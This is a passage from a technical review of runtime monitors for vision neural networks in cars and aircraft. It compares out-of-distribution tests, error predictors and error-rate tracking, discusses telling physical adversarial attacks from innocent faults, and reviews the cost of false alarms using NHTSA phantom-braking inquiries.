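| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | – | – | – |

None of the validation images came from a shifted distribution, so every alarm in the table is false if the monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. By that standard, the last traffic-sign monitor has a false-alarm rate of 4.58%. But more than half of its alarms were for images the classifier got wrong, and would count as correct if the goal were to detect errors.

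The traffic-sign figures rest on very few images. The percentages are consistent with 240 images, which would mean 11 alarms at γ = 3, 6 of them on errors. With so few alarms, the true share that fall on errors could plausibly be between 23% and 83%. At γ = 0, the same calculation gives 79 alarms, 8 of them on errors. Raising γ from 0 to 3 therefore removed 66 of 71 unnecessary alarms and lost two useful ones.

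Cheng and colleagues do not report how many errors the monitor missed, but for the digits this can be calculated from their other figures. The network misread 1.19% of the digits. At γ = 2 the monitor raised alarms on 0.6% of images, and 31.66% of those were errors, so it caught errors on 0.19% of images, or about one error in six. Making the alarms more trustworthy meant missing most of the errors.

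### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues compared the approaches on the safety-critical task of finding the runway in a camera image during landing. They ran a small object detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. They counted an output as wrong if the detector missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. By this strict standard, 20.2% of outputs were wrong.

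The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the specified approach path. The second tested whether the image was unfamiliar, using its brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges. The third looked for errors by drawing boxes around the network features of correct training detections, as Outside-the-Box does. The first three numeric columns give shares of all images.

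| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected | Share of alarms on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Network features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of its alarms would be for wrong outputs, so the test for unfamiliar inputs was hardly better than chance at finding errors on these images. The error monitor caught about as many errors with fewer than half the unnecessary rejections.

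The result reversed when the team corrupted the images. They applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths, and the unfamiliar-input monitor caught more errors in 14 of the 15 combinations. Three of them show the range:

| Corruption | Wrong outputs | Image properties: caught / correct rejected | Network features: caught / correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19.9% / 58.7% | 5.7% / 8.6% |
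| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |

Every foggy image is unfamiliar, so none of the first monitor's alarms in the fog row is false if the target is unfamiliar inputs, but three-quarters are false if the target is wrong outputs. The monitor could not separate the foggy images the detector would get wrong from the rest, so it caught most of the errors by rejecting nearly four-fifths of all foggy images.

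In strong noise, the error monitor did worse than chance. Only 36% of its alarms were for wrong outputs, although 82% of all outputs were wrong. One likely reason is that the monitor tests the features of detected runways, so it has nothing to test when noise prevents the detector from finding one. A monitor that depends on the network can fail when the network does.

Both monitors were deliberately simple, so the experiment does not show how well the best monitor of each kind would do. Dario and colleagues recommend running the input tests first, then the error monitor on whatever passes. They conclude that all of these monitors still reject too many correct outputs for a safety-critical system.

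### Learning to predict missed pedestrians

A monitor can learn directly from past errors. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran a standard object detector on 64,115 labelled photographs of people and marked each photograph as unsafe if the detector had missed anyone. They then trained a second network to predict these marks by comparing the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. The second network treats a large angle between the two sets of features as a sign of failure.

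The detector found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 new photographs. With the trained monitor's threshold set to reject 5% of safe photographs, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. Replacing the monitor with any of three OOD scores computed from the detector's features raised the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. The OOD scores separated safe from unsafe photographs with an AUROC of 52% to 54%, where 50% is chance, compared with 92.9% for the monitor.

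The comparison is somewhat unfair because the OOD scores were not trained on examples of failures. A simpler network trained on the same marks, using only DINO's features, reached 69.1%. So the marks alone do not explain the gain, and comparing the two sets of features seems to help too.

The trained monitor's advantage shrank on unfamiliar images. Across six sets, including sketches, paintings and bad weather, the detector found 29.1% of people on average, or 34.2% in the images the monitor accepted. Using the best OOD score to select images instead gave 32.8%, and it did better than the trained monitor on sketches and handmade figures. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar domains too, which contradicts its results. In bad weather, the set closest to what a car would face, the monitor raised the figure from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the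 people in accepted images.

Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet studied latency. Their monitor runs a second large network on each frame, which could be a problem at 20 frames per second. Engineers must also decide which misses matter, because a single undetected person in a distant crowd makes the whole photograph unsafe.

A monitor can also use known failures without a label for every image. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) gives a vision-language model recent driving images and a list of failure types found in earlier logs. The list helped the model anticipate failures sooner, and in one demonstration an alarm triggered a switch to a simpler planner, which avoided a collision. Such a list is less useful for failures unlike any in the logs.

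### Tracking the error rate

Instead of judging each output, a monitor can test whether errors have become too frequent. In Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, each output has a loss z between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. The null hypothesis is that the expected loss, given the past, never exceeds a limit ε. The test has the same form as the one that Monroy Muñoz and colleagues use for object tracking, so each output multiplies the evidence by

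1 + λ(z − ε)

where λ is again the size of the bet. Raising an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/δ keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below δ.

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and λ = 1, a wrong label multiplies the evidence by 1.9 and a correct one by 0.9. If exactly 10% of labels are wrong, the average multiplier is 1. If the error rate rises to 50%, the evidence typically passes 10 after about nine outputs.

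As in the tracking test, the guarantee holds even if successive frames depend on one another. Timans and colleagues also set λ to zero while the average of recent losses is below ε, so the accumulated evidence does not keep shrinking during a long nominal period.

One experiment used satellite images taken over 16 years, with a classifier trained on the first 11 years and monitored on the rest. Raising an alarm when the average loss passed the limit produced premature alarms. Of the methods that kept false alarms under control, the betting test was the fastest, though it was slower than the simple average. In another experiment, the monitored output was an OOD alarm, and the loss counted both its false alarms and its missed detections. A system can therefore use one layer to test for unfamiliar inputs and another to track errors.

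The method assumes the true label arrives after every decision, so for a camera classifier, someone has to supply those labels or a substitute.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones from another network. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

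error rate on unlabelled images, by synthetic labels + (error rate on labelled images, by true labels − error rate on the same images, by synthetic labels)

Suppose the error rate estimated from synthetic labels is 12% on the unlabelled images and 15% on the labelled images, where the true labels give 20%. The synthetic labels underestimate the error rate on the labelled images by 5 percentage points, and adding this to 12% gives a corrected estimate of 17%. The corrected estimate is right on average, however bad the synthetic labels are, provided that the labelled images are a fair sample of the stream. Better synthetic labels make the estimate less noisy, so the alarm comes sooner.

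In one test, the team gradually added noise to photographs, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error rate since the start passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the true labels at about step 800. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the test. Such methods also need assumptions about how well calibrated the classifier is, or how often the labelling network errs, and those assumptions are hard to check after conditions have changed.

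At 20 frames per second, 160 steps of 16 images take a little over two minutes, and someone would have to label more than one frame per second without delay. If the labels arrive a day late, the alarm will too. The test also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a vehicle.

Averaging errors since the start adds a further delay. Suppose a car drives for an hour with 2% errors and then enters conditions with 50% errors. The average takes about seven minutes to reach 7%, even if every label is available immediately. Timans and colleagues apply their limit to the current expected loss, which avoids this particular delay.

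### Which target suits which system

Supporters of input tests can argue that so-called false alarms in fog are useful even though the classifier labelled the input correctly. The engineers never measured the classifier's error rate in fog, so one correct label there is little evidence that the next will be correct. The alarm warns the controller that the measured error rate no longer applies. The landing experiment adds a practical reason to use input tests, since the input test still worked in noise where both the detector and its error monitor failed.

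Those who favor looking for wrong outputs can reply that even a perfect test for unfamiliar inputs would miss every error the classifier makes on familiar ones. Engineers also want the classifier to handle many unfamiliar conditions. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether the aim is to cope with a change or to flag it, because the two can conflict. When they trained a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar images, its accuracy on altered images of known objects fell by more than 10%.

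Input tests suit systems with narrow operating conditions, rare departures from them and a fallback that causes little disruption, such as an aircraft that can abort a landing and try again. They also suit sensor faults, which engineers would want to know about even while the classifier's outputs remain correct. Error prediction suits systems that constantly receive unfamiliar but harmless inputs and have a large record of the failures that matter, such as missed pedestrians. Tracking the error rate suits decisions that can wait for true labels, such as whether to withdraw a classifier from a fleet.

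A car needs more than one kind of monitor. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring the sensor data, the model and its inferences together, and looking for both single odd inputs and gradual shifts. In the braking car, an input test could stop the car when snow covers the lens, and an error predictor could detect missed pedestrians on ordinary streets. The fleet's engineers could label a random sample of frames each night to check whether the classifier is getting worse. But the first two monitors both trigger the brakes, so each adds unnecessary stops.

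## Can a monitor tell an attack from an unfamiliar but innocent input?

A monitor that compares frames with nominal data cannot identify the cause of an alarm. Fog, a dog, a cracked lens or paint applied by an attacker could all produce the same low p-value.

To attribute an alarm to an attack, the monitor needs a second test, whose null hypothesis is that the frame is non-nominal for an innocent reason. To calibrate this test, engineers would need more than data from ordinary driving. They would need a fair sample of innocent non-nominal frames, with every kind of weather, animal, roadworks and sensor fault in realistic proportions. If they set the threshold using only foggy and snowy frames, they would have no guarantee of how often the test would mistake a dirty lens for an attack. Attackers can choose what their attacks look like, so any test for attacks depends on the assumption that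 attacks share some feature that innocent non-nominal frames lack.

### Two black lines on a corner

In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos tried their monitors on a simulated car whose network turned camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. They trained the monitors on 506 images from attack-free drives in clear and cloudy weather. Then they ran 105 drives around a right-hand corner where an attacker had painted two black lines on the road, varying the lines' position and angle. The car crashed in 69 drives. The monitors, which used the martingale tests described earlier, raised an alarm in all 105.

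This is a perfect score for detecting departures, but about a third of the alarms came on drives without a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos leave to further research how to tell harmful lines from harmless ones using only the images.

The alarms did not show that the lines were an attack, either. The monitors' training data contained no such lines, so the monitors might well have reacted the same way to skid marks or strips of fresh tar. The experiment included no innocent markings for comparison, and every drive had painted lines, so a monitor that sounded continuously would also have scored 105 out of 105.

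### Labels that change when the image barely does

Many attacks move an image just across the boundary between two labels, so another small change may move it back. Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, use this instability as a cue:

1. Run the classifier on the image x and keep its softmax output g(x).
2. Compress x slightly, as a JPEG of quality 92, to get x′.
3. Run the classifier on x′ to get g(x′).
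4. Measure how far the two outputs differ, and call x adversarial if the difference reaches a threshold τ.

VisionGuard measures the difference between the two outputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums g(x) × ln(g(x) / g(x′)) over all labels. The result depends on which output comes first, so VisionGuard computes it both ways and keeps the smaller value. With two labels, a change in output from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.85, 0.15) gives a difference of about 0.01, while a change from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.20, 0.80) gives about 1.1.

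The method needs only one extra run of the classifier per frame, which would take about 4 milliseconds in the braking car. But Kantaros and colleagues choose τ using both clean and attacked images, so the threshold depends on which attacks the engineers have collected. On handwritten digits, the AUROC ranged from 57% to 96% across four attack methods at several strengths. For one method it fell from 94% to 80% as the alterations grew, perhaps because compression could no longer bring the image back across the boundary.

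Stickers on a traffic sign survive compression better than invisible noise does, so to detect stickers, the monitor changes the image's brightness instead of compressing it. Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, used this version with a classifier for American signs. At the threshold they chose, it flagged 80% of attacked images and 19% of clean ones. To reduce these errors, they added a majority vote, so a sign counts as attacked only if the monitor has flagged at least half of the last T frames.

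The vote was tested on phone videos of real signs, filmed at 30 frames per second as the camera approached from about 15 metres. The table shows the share of frames judged correctly, averaged over five videos.

| Sign | Single frame | T = 10 | T = 30 | All frames so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, clean | 87.4% | 88.6% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| Speed limit, clean | 85.4% | 87.4% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| Yield, clean | 92.6% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
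| Stop, attacked | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Speed limit, attacked | 95.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Yield, attacked | 86.3% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 83.3% |

Kaur and colleagues prove that voting helps if the monitor is right on each frame with a probability p above one half, its errors are independent, and the number of frames exceeds

2 × (ln 2 − ln(1 − p)) / (2p − 1)²

This gives 13 frames for p = 0.8 and 81 for p = 0.6. The paper's example values are half what its formula gives. The bound is conservative, since at p = 0.8 a vote over three independent frames would be right 90% of the time.

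Voting improved the monitor's accuracy on the videos much less than it would have if errors in different frames were independent. For clean stop signs, the monitor judged 87.4% of single frames correctly. With independent errors, a vote with T = 10 would be right more than 99% of the time, but it was right only 88.6% of the time. The errors evidently cluster in certain videos or stretches of video, as they would if glare affected many frames in a row.

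Voting can also make a poor monitor worse. When Kaur and colleagues applied the vote to a detector that removes noise and checks whether the label changes, its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 48% to 40% as they widened the voting window to the whole video.

Innocent conditions can produce the same instability. If a sign stands in deep shade or has snow over half of it, the classifier may be close to the boundary between two labels, and a brighter image can change the label it chooses. The clean videos were all filmed in daytime, so the accuracies in the table are weak evidence of how often this would happen in bad weather.

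### One detector for every cause

*GIT* (Lust and Condurache, 2023) provides direct evidence that labels can also be unstable for innocent reasons. Its detector makes several altered copies of an image with smoothing filters and an autoencoder. For each copy, it measures how strongly the network's output contradicts the original label, using the size of the weight changes that would remove the contradiction. A small trained model combines these measurements into one number that estimates whether the label is wrong.

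Lust and Condurache trained this final model on images from a single attack method and tested it on other sources of error. For one network on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Source of the wrong labels | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attacks, four methods | 92–99% |
| Simulated sensor noise, three kinds | 95–96% |
| Ordinary errors on unaltered images | 87% |
| Pictures from other datasets | 74–85% |

Although the detector was trained only on attacks, it recognised errors caused by sensor noise about as well. Its cue shows that a label is fragile, which helps an engineer catch wrong outputs but not identify their cause.

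Learning did not transfer as well in the other direction. A detector trained only on ordinary errors had an AUROC of 17% on one attack method, far worse than guessing. A joint detector still needs examples of attacks in its training data, even if it doesn't label them as attacks.

An engineer might hope to attribute alarms by combining instability with an OOD score. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 such scores on attacked images and found none of them adequate. Only two, both based on the Mahalanobis distance, detected some of the attacks. An unstable label on a frame with an ordinary OOD score might therefore point to an invisible perturbation. But each combination also has innocent explanations:

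| OOD score | Label stays the same | Label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pedestrian at noon; an ordinary van that an attacker has parked at a confusing angle | Invisible perturbation; a nominal scene that the classifier finds ambiguous |
| High | Fog that the classifier handles well; painted lines that mislead it in any light | Stickers on a sign; sensor noise; fog that the classifier handles badly |

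### Objects that move like something else

A monitor can also check whether an object moves in a way that fits its label. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) built such a monitor, PercepGuard, in *That Person Moves Like A Car*. It works with software that draws a box around each object, labels it, and follows the box from frame to frame.

PercepGuard passes the position, height and width of each successive bounding box to a recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary of the track. The network predicts what the object is from this summary, without the image. A pedestrian's box, for instance, is usually tall and narrow and near the edge of the picture, while the box around the car ahead tends to stay in the middle. If the network predicts "car" and the object detector's label is "person", the monitor raises an alarm.

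PercepGuard disagreed with the detector on 5% of tracks in real driving footage without attacks, and on 8% in simulated footage. These rates apply to each object, so if ten objects are in view and the errors are independent, a 5% rate gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

Man and colleagues report that five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, are enough for a decision. But their footage had only five frames per second, so those five frames covered most of a second of movement. A faster camera may need many more frames to record the same motion.

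PercepGuard was also tested against attackers who knew about it and tried to evade it. In some of these tests, it also received the car's own speed and the car's speed relative to the object. The rates below are for objects that the attack caused the detector to mislabel.

| PercepGuard's inputs | Attacker | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes only | Unaware of the monitor | 99.6–100% |
| Boxes only | Aware of the monitor | 86–99% |
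| Boxes and speeds | Aware, controls the camera image | 99% |
| Boxes and speeds | Aware, also controls the car's speed sensor | 85% |
| Boxes and speeds | Aware, also controls the lidar | 98% |
| Boxes and speeds | Aware, controls all three | 73% |

The first two rows come from real footage and the others from simulation, so the speeds may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result makes sense, because an object that stays directly in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h is unlikely to be a pedestrian, whatever the shape of its box.

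In drives with real vehicles, the team used a screen or projector to show misleading images on the back of the vehicle in front. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses happened when the vehicles were moving at about 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

A mismatch is more directly a sign of a wrong label or track than of an attack, although Man and colleagues treat it as a sign of attack. A bus with a life-size photograph of a person on the back would cause the same mismatch without an attacker. So would a worker riding on the back of a refuse lorry, even though the label "person" is correct. Man and colleagues note that objects of different classes can appear to move alike, for example when the camera car is turning, and that this causes some of the false alarms.

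### A detector that names the attack

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, go further and train a network to identify the type of attack. Their detector, AD², labels each input as benign or as one of three attacks on the cameras. The first attack blurs the picture by disturbing the image stabiliser with sound, the second adds coloured strips through electromagnetic interference, and the third inserts ghost objects digitally.

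AD² takes images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments. A convolutional network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One transformer block then compares the three views and another compares the two moments, because an attack may disturb the agreement between cameras or between frames. A final layer outputs the label. The detector is small and takes 0.16 milliseconds per input on a graphics card.

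The monitor labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly. The samples came from a different simulated route than the training data, but the same three simulated attacks appeared in both. A general out-of-distribution method tested alongside it recognised every blurred sample but none of those with ghost objects, so the monitor seems to have needed examples of the attacks to achieve this result.

The perfect score is little evidence of accurate attribution on a real road, because AD² has no label for an innocent fault. A loose camera mounting also blurs the picture, a failing cable can produce coloured strips, and a reflection in the windscreen can resemble a ghost object. The network must classify each of these as either benign or an attack, just as the digit classifier in an earlier example had to assign a digit to a picture of a boot. Sahu and colleagues did not test how the network would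 classify such faults.

The test also included too few benign samples to establish a very low error rate. None of the 1,780 benign samples was mistaken for an attack, but if the samples were independent, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.17% at 95% confidence. At 20 frames per second, that would be about two errors a minute.

### Why most suspected attacks would be innocent

Even a good cue gives weak evidence of an attack if attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 non-nominal episodes is an attack, and that a cue fires on 90% of attacks and 5% of innocent episodes. Among 100,000 non-nominal episodes there are 100 attacks, and the cue fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 4,995 of the 99,900 innocent ones. The chance that an episode is an attack, given that the cue has fired, is therefore

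90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

The cue is 18 times as likely to fire on an attack as on an innocent episode, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 18, from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 55. The result depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Attacks among non-nominal episodes | Chance of an attack when the cue fires | Innocent firing rate needed to make this chance 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.09% |
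| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 10% |

Nobody knows which row of the table applies to a given car, and the answer can change overnight. If an attacker paints lines at a busy junction, every passing car will encounter them, so the attack rate there will be far higher than elsewhere.

A second cue of the same quality would raise the chance in the first row to about 24% if the two cues were independent given the cause. The cues described above probably aren't, because an ordinary classification error can make a label both unstable and inconsistent with the object's motion, which would trigger both cues with no attacker present.

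The 5% in this example is also probably too low. PercepGuard's false-alarm rate of 5% and VisionGuard's 19% on traffic signs come from ordinary, unattacked images. Telling attacks from innocent causes requires the false-alarm rate on innocent but non-nominal inputs, such as foggy scenes and images from faulty cameras. Classifiers make more errors on these inputs, and these cues are likely to trigger more often. An accurate published false-alarm rate can therefore greatly understate how often a monitor would mistake bad weather for an attack.

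### When attacked data resemble nominal data

Better cues can't remove every error, because an attack may produce data that also occur innocently. Total variation distance measures this overlap. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, use it to define attacks that no detector can reliably find. For a nominal distribution P with density p and an attacked distribution Q with density q, the distance is

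TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs, and this leads directly to a limit on detection:

1. Let A be the set of inputs on which a monitor raises an alarm. Its false-alarm probability is P(A), and its missed-detection probability is 1 − Q(A).
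2. The sum of the two is 1 − (Q(A) − P(A)).
3. The difference in brackets can't exceed TV(P, Q), so the sum is at least 1 − TV(P, Q).

If the distance is 0.3, the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.7. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% must then miss at least 69% of attacks, whatever its design. In the earlier example of two bell curves two standard deviations apart, the distance is 0.68, so the errors must add up to at least 32%. The threshold with 5% false alarms and 36% misses has a total of 41%, which is above this minimum.

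The inputs can be sequences of frames instead of single frames, and longer sequences may be easier to distinguish. If each frame has a distance of 0.3 and the frames are independent, a sequence of five can have a distance of up to 0.83. But if the camera keeps producing the same picture, the distance stays at 0.3.

The same argument applies to attribution if P describes innocent non-nominal inputs. If attackers imitate innocent accidents perfectly, as with the strip of black tape mentioned earlier, the distance is 0 and no test on the images can do better than guessing. Processing the images can't increase the distance, so the monitor would need other information, such as a recording of somebody placing the tape.

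Engineers can't calculate this distance for real camera images because they don't know the densities, but they can infer a minimum from a monitor's error rates. If a monitor raises false alarms on 5% of nominal images and misses 1% of images altered by a certain attack, the distance must be at least 0.94. An attack that people can't see may still produce a large distance, for instance if it always leaves a faint pattern that never occurs in nominal images. So the bound alone doesn't explain why small perturbations are so hard for monitors to detect.

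### From a detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, approaches small perturbations differently. Suppose a classifier can reject an input instead of labelling it. Tramèr calls it a robust detector at distance ε for an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within distance ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly. The paper shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that withstands alterations up to ε/2 without rejecting anything:

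1. Take an altered image y that lies within ε/2 of the unknown original x, and run the detector on it. If the detector gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects y, search all images within ε/2 of y for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of y and the detector accepts it. The label is also correct, because any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from y, and y is at most ε/2 from x. The image is therefore at most ε from x, and within that distance the detector correctly labels every image it accepts.

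For a neural network, nobody knows how to search all the images near y efficiently, so the classifier this construction produces is impractical. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly rule out a practical detector that is much better than any practical robust classifier.

Tramèr nevertheless argues that strong claims about detectors should raise suspicion. The construction needs no extra training data, and evidence as of 2022 suggested that robust classifiers were limited by data rather than computing power. If so, anyone who built a very robust detector would also have made an unrecognized breakthrough in classification.

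The paper applies this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, reportedly handled 75% of images correctly under attacks of size 2.9. By the theorem, this implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks of size 1.45, where the best existing one reached 30%. Detectors tested only on attacks designed without regard to the detector have often failed later against attacks designed to evade them. VisionGuard's main results and all of AD²'s results come from tests that used only the first kind of attack.

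The theorem also works in reverse, so a classifier robust at ε/2 gives an inefficient detector robust at ε. Results for methods with mathematically certified robustness fit this relationship well. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% accuracy under attacks of size 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% under attacks twice as large.

Neither direction of the theorem applies directly to the painted lines or to stickers on signs. The proof adds two distances, which isn't valid for the usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers. Tramèr leaves patches as an open question. PercepGuard's results therefore don't conflict with the theorem, particularly since PercepGuard also uses motion and speed.

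### When the cause would change the response

While the car is moving, telling an attack from bad weather matters only if the two call for different fallbacks, and often they don't. Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe halt, or a backup controller that parks the car, once AD² detects an attack. Either would also suit a camera covered in snow.

An attack can call for a different response from an innocent unfamiliar input when the attacker wants the car to stop. Man and colleagues describe an attack that makes the car ahead look like a person, so that the vehicle behind brakes on a motorway. If the monitor's fallback is also to brake, the attack succeeds even when it is detected. A better response would be to ignore the camera's label and follow the car ahead using radar or lidar.

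But a car shouldn't choose this response based on one cue. In the base-rate example, it would treat about 55 innocent departures as attacks for every actual attack, and some of those innocent cases would involve a real person on the road. A safer design would make the choice depend on whether the other sensors can confirm that the lane is clear. That check helps whether an attacker or a photograph on the back of a bus caused the camera's error.

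The cause matters more after the drive, because it determines what engineers should fix. They would collect foggy training images if the cause was fog, repair the camera if it was a sensor fault, and have the lines removed and warn other drivers if someone had painted false ones. They can also visit the site or check recordings from other cars at the same corner, which a single car cannot do. At the rates in the example, they would have to examine about 56 flagged episodes to find one attack. That is feasible for people with a few days, but not for a car that must decide within a second.

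## What does a false alarm cost the controlled system?

A vehicle reacts to an alarm before engineers investigate it. If the alarm is false, the reaction interrupts whatever the vehicle was doing, may endanger someone, and gives the people on board a reason to distrust the next alarm. These effects depend heavily on the fallback, so the same false-alarm rate can be harmless in one system and unacceptable in another.

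### A needless stop in traffic

Suppose the braking car is travelling at 90 km/h with another car 25 metres behind it, a gap of one second. A false alarm makes it brake to a standstill at 8 m/s². The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. By then the front car is 12 m/s slower, and the difference stays the same while both cars brake. The car behind hits the front car 2.8 seconds after the alarm, at a relative speed of 43 km/h. With a gap of 50 metres, it would stop about 12 metres behind the front car.

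A brief slowdown is much less dangerous. If the front car loses 20 mph (32 km/h) within one second and then holds its speed, the same driver uses up about 14 of the 25 metres before the two speeds match again. A car only 10 metres behind would still hit the front car.

### The record of unexpected braking

The best field evidence comes from driver-assistance software that brakes for obstacles that aren't there. These false activations show the consequences of needless braking, but they don't indicate how often an OOD monitor would be wrong, because they aren't alarms from such a monitor.

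In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The opening document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), counts 354 complaints over nine months, often about repeated braking in a single drive. The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), gives 314 complaints for the same date. It covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 incidents, mostly from Tesla's records.

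Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many said the braking happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. The reported figures imply decelerations from a gentle 1.5 m/s² or so (10 mph over three seconds) to about 9 m/s², which is emergency braking (20 mph over one second). Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

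Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before it closed the inquiry. The closing document is dated 29 June, and Reuters reported the closure in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA said it closed the inquiry because the cars had stayed in their lanes, the gap to the vehicles behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision, and the demonstrated hazard was low. It added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect exists.

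The absence of collisions is stronger evidence than the fall in complaints. Complaints had risen around a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage, so the counts partly reflect publicity. They also aren't adjusted for how far the cars drove. If the incidents were independent and owners reported every collision, no collisions in 25,900 incidents would put the risk below about 1 in 8,600 per incident, with 95% confidence. However, this estimate applies to short slowdowns with a driver ready to override them. The risk could be much higher for a monitor whose fallback is a full stop in the lane.

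A French case is closer to that fallback. Topalidou (2026) reports in *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'* that eleven drivers filed a legal complaint in July 2026, saying their cars' automatic emergency braking had stopped them without warning. One driver said this happened at 100 km/h on a motorway. The cause is still unknown, and the French Transport Ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults. The Tesla inquiry concerned cruise control and the more automated features Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, not emergency braking.

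Missed detections have also led to an inquiry, and that one did involve collisions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software includes a kind of monitor, a system that should detect when poor visibility has degraded the software's performance and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the suspected problem as a failure to do either.

### The emergency-braking standard

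Regulators face the same trade-off when they decide how well automatic brakes must work. In May 2024, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) set a final US standard for emergency braking in new cars. It requires systems that activate at up to 90 mph and avoid vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency asks for data on false-positive braking and the safety risks of unexpected braking. According to the announcement, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. More sensitive braking systems would miss fewer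 hazards but brake needlessly more often. The proposal includes procedures for checking that a braking system can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and said it "further imperils" road users (Perez, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, 2026). Most new cars already have automatic emergency braking, so the dispute is about its performance. Manufacturers have met a voluntary commitment to fit it to nearly all US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

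### Drivers who override the alarm

Pressing the accelerator was the right response in the Tesla incidents because nothing was ahead of the car. But a driver who has done this ten times may do it again when the obstacle is real.

Suppose a sensitive monitor detects 95% of hazards but raises so many false alarms that the driver cancels 40% of its stops without checking the road. The car then stops for only 57% of hazards. If a less sensitive monitor detects 80% of hazards and the driver cancels only 5% of its stops, the car stops for 76%. These cancellation rates are invented. NHTSA gives no figures for how many drivers overrode a justified intervention or stopped using the software, so we can't tell from its inquiry how large this effect is.

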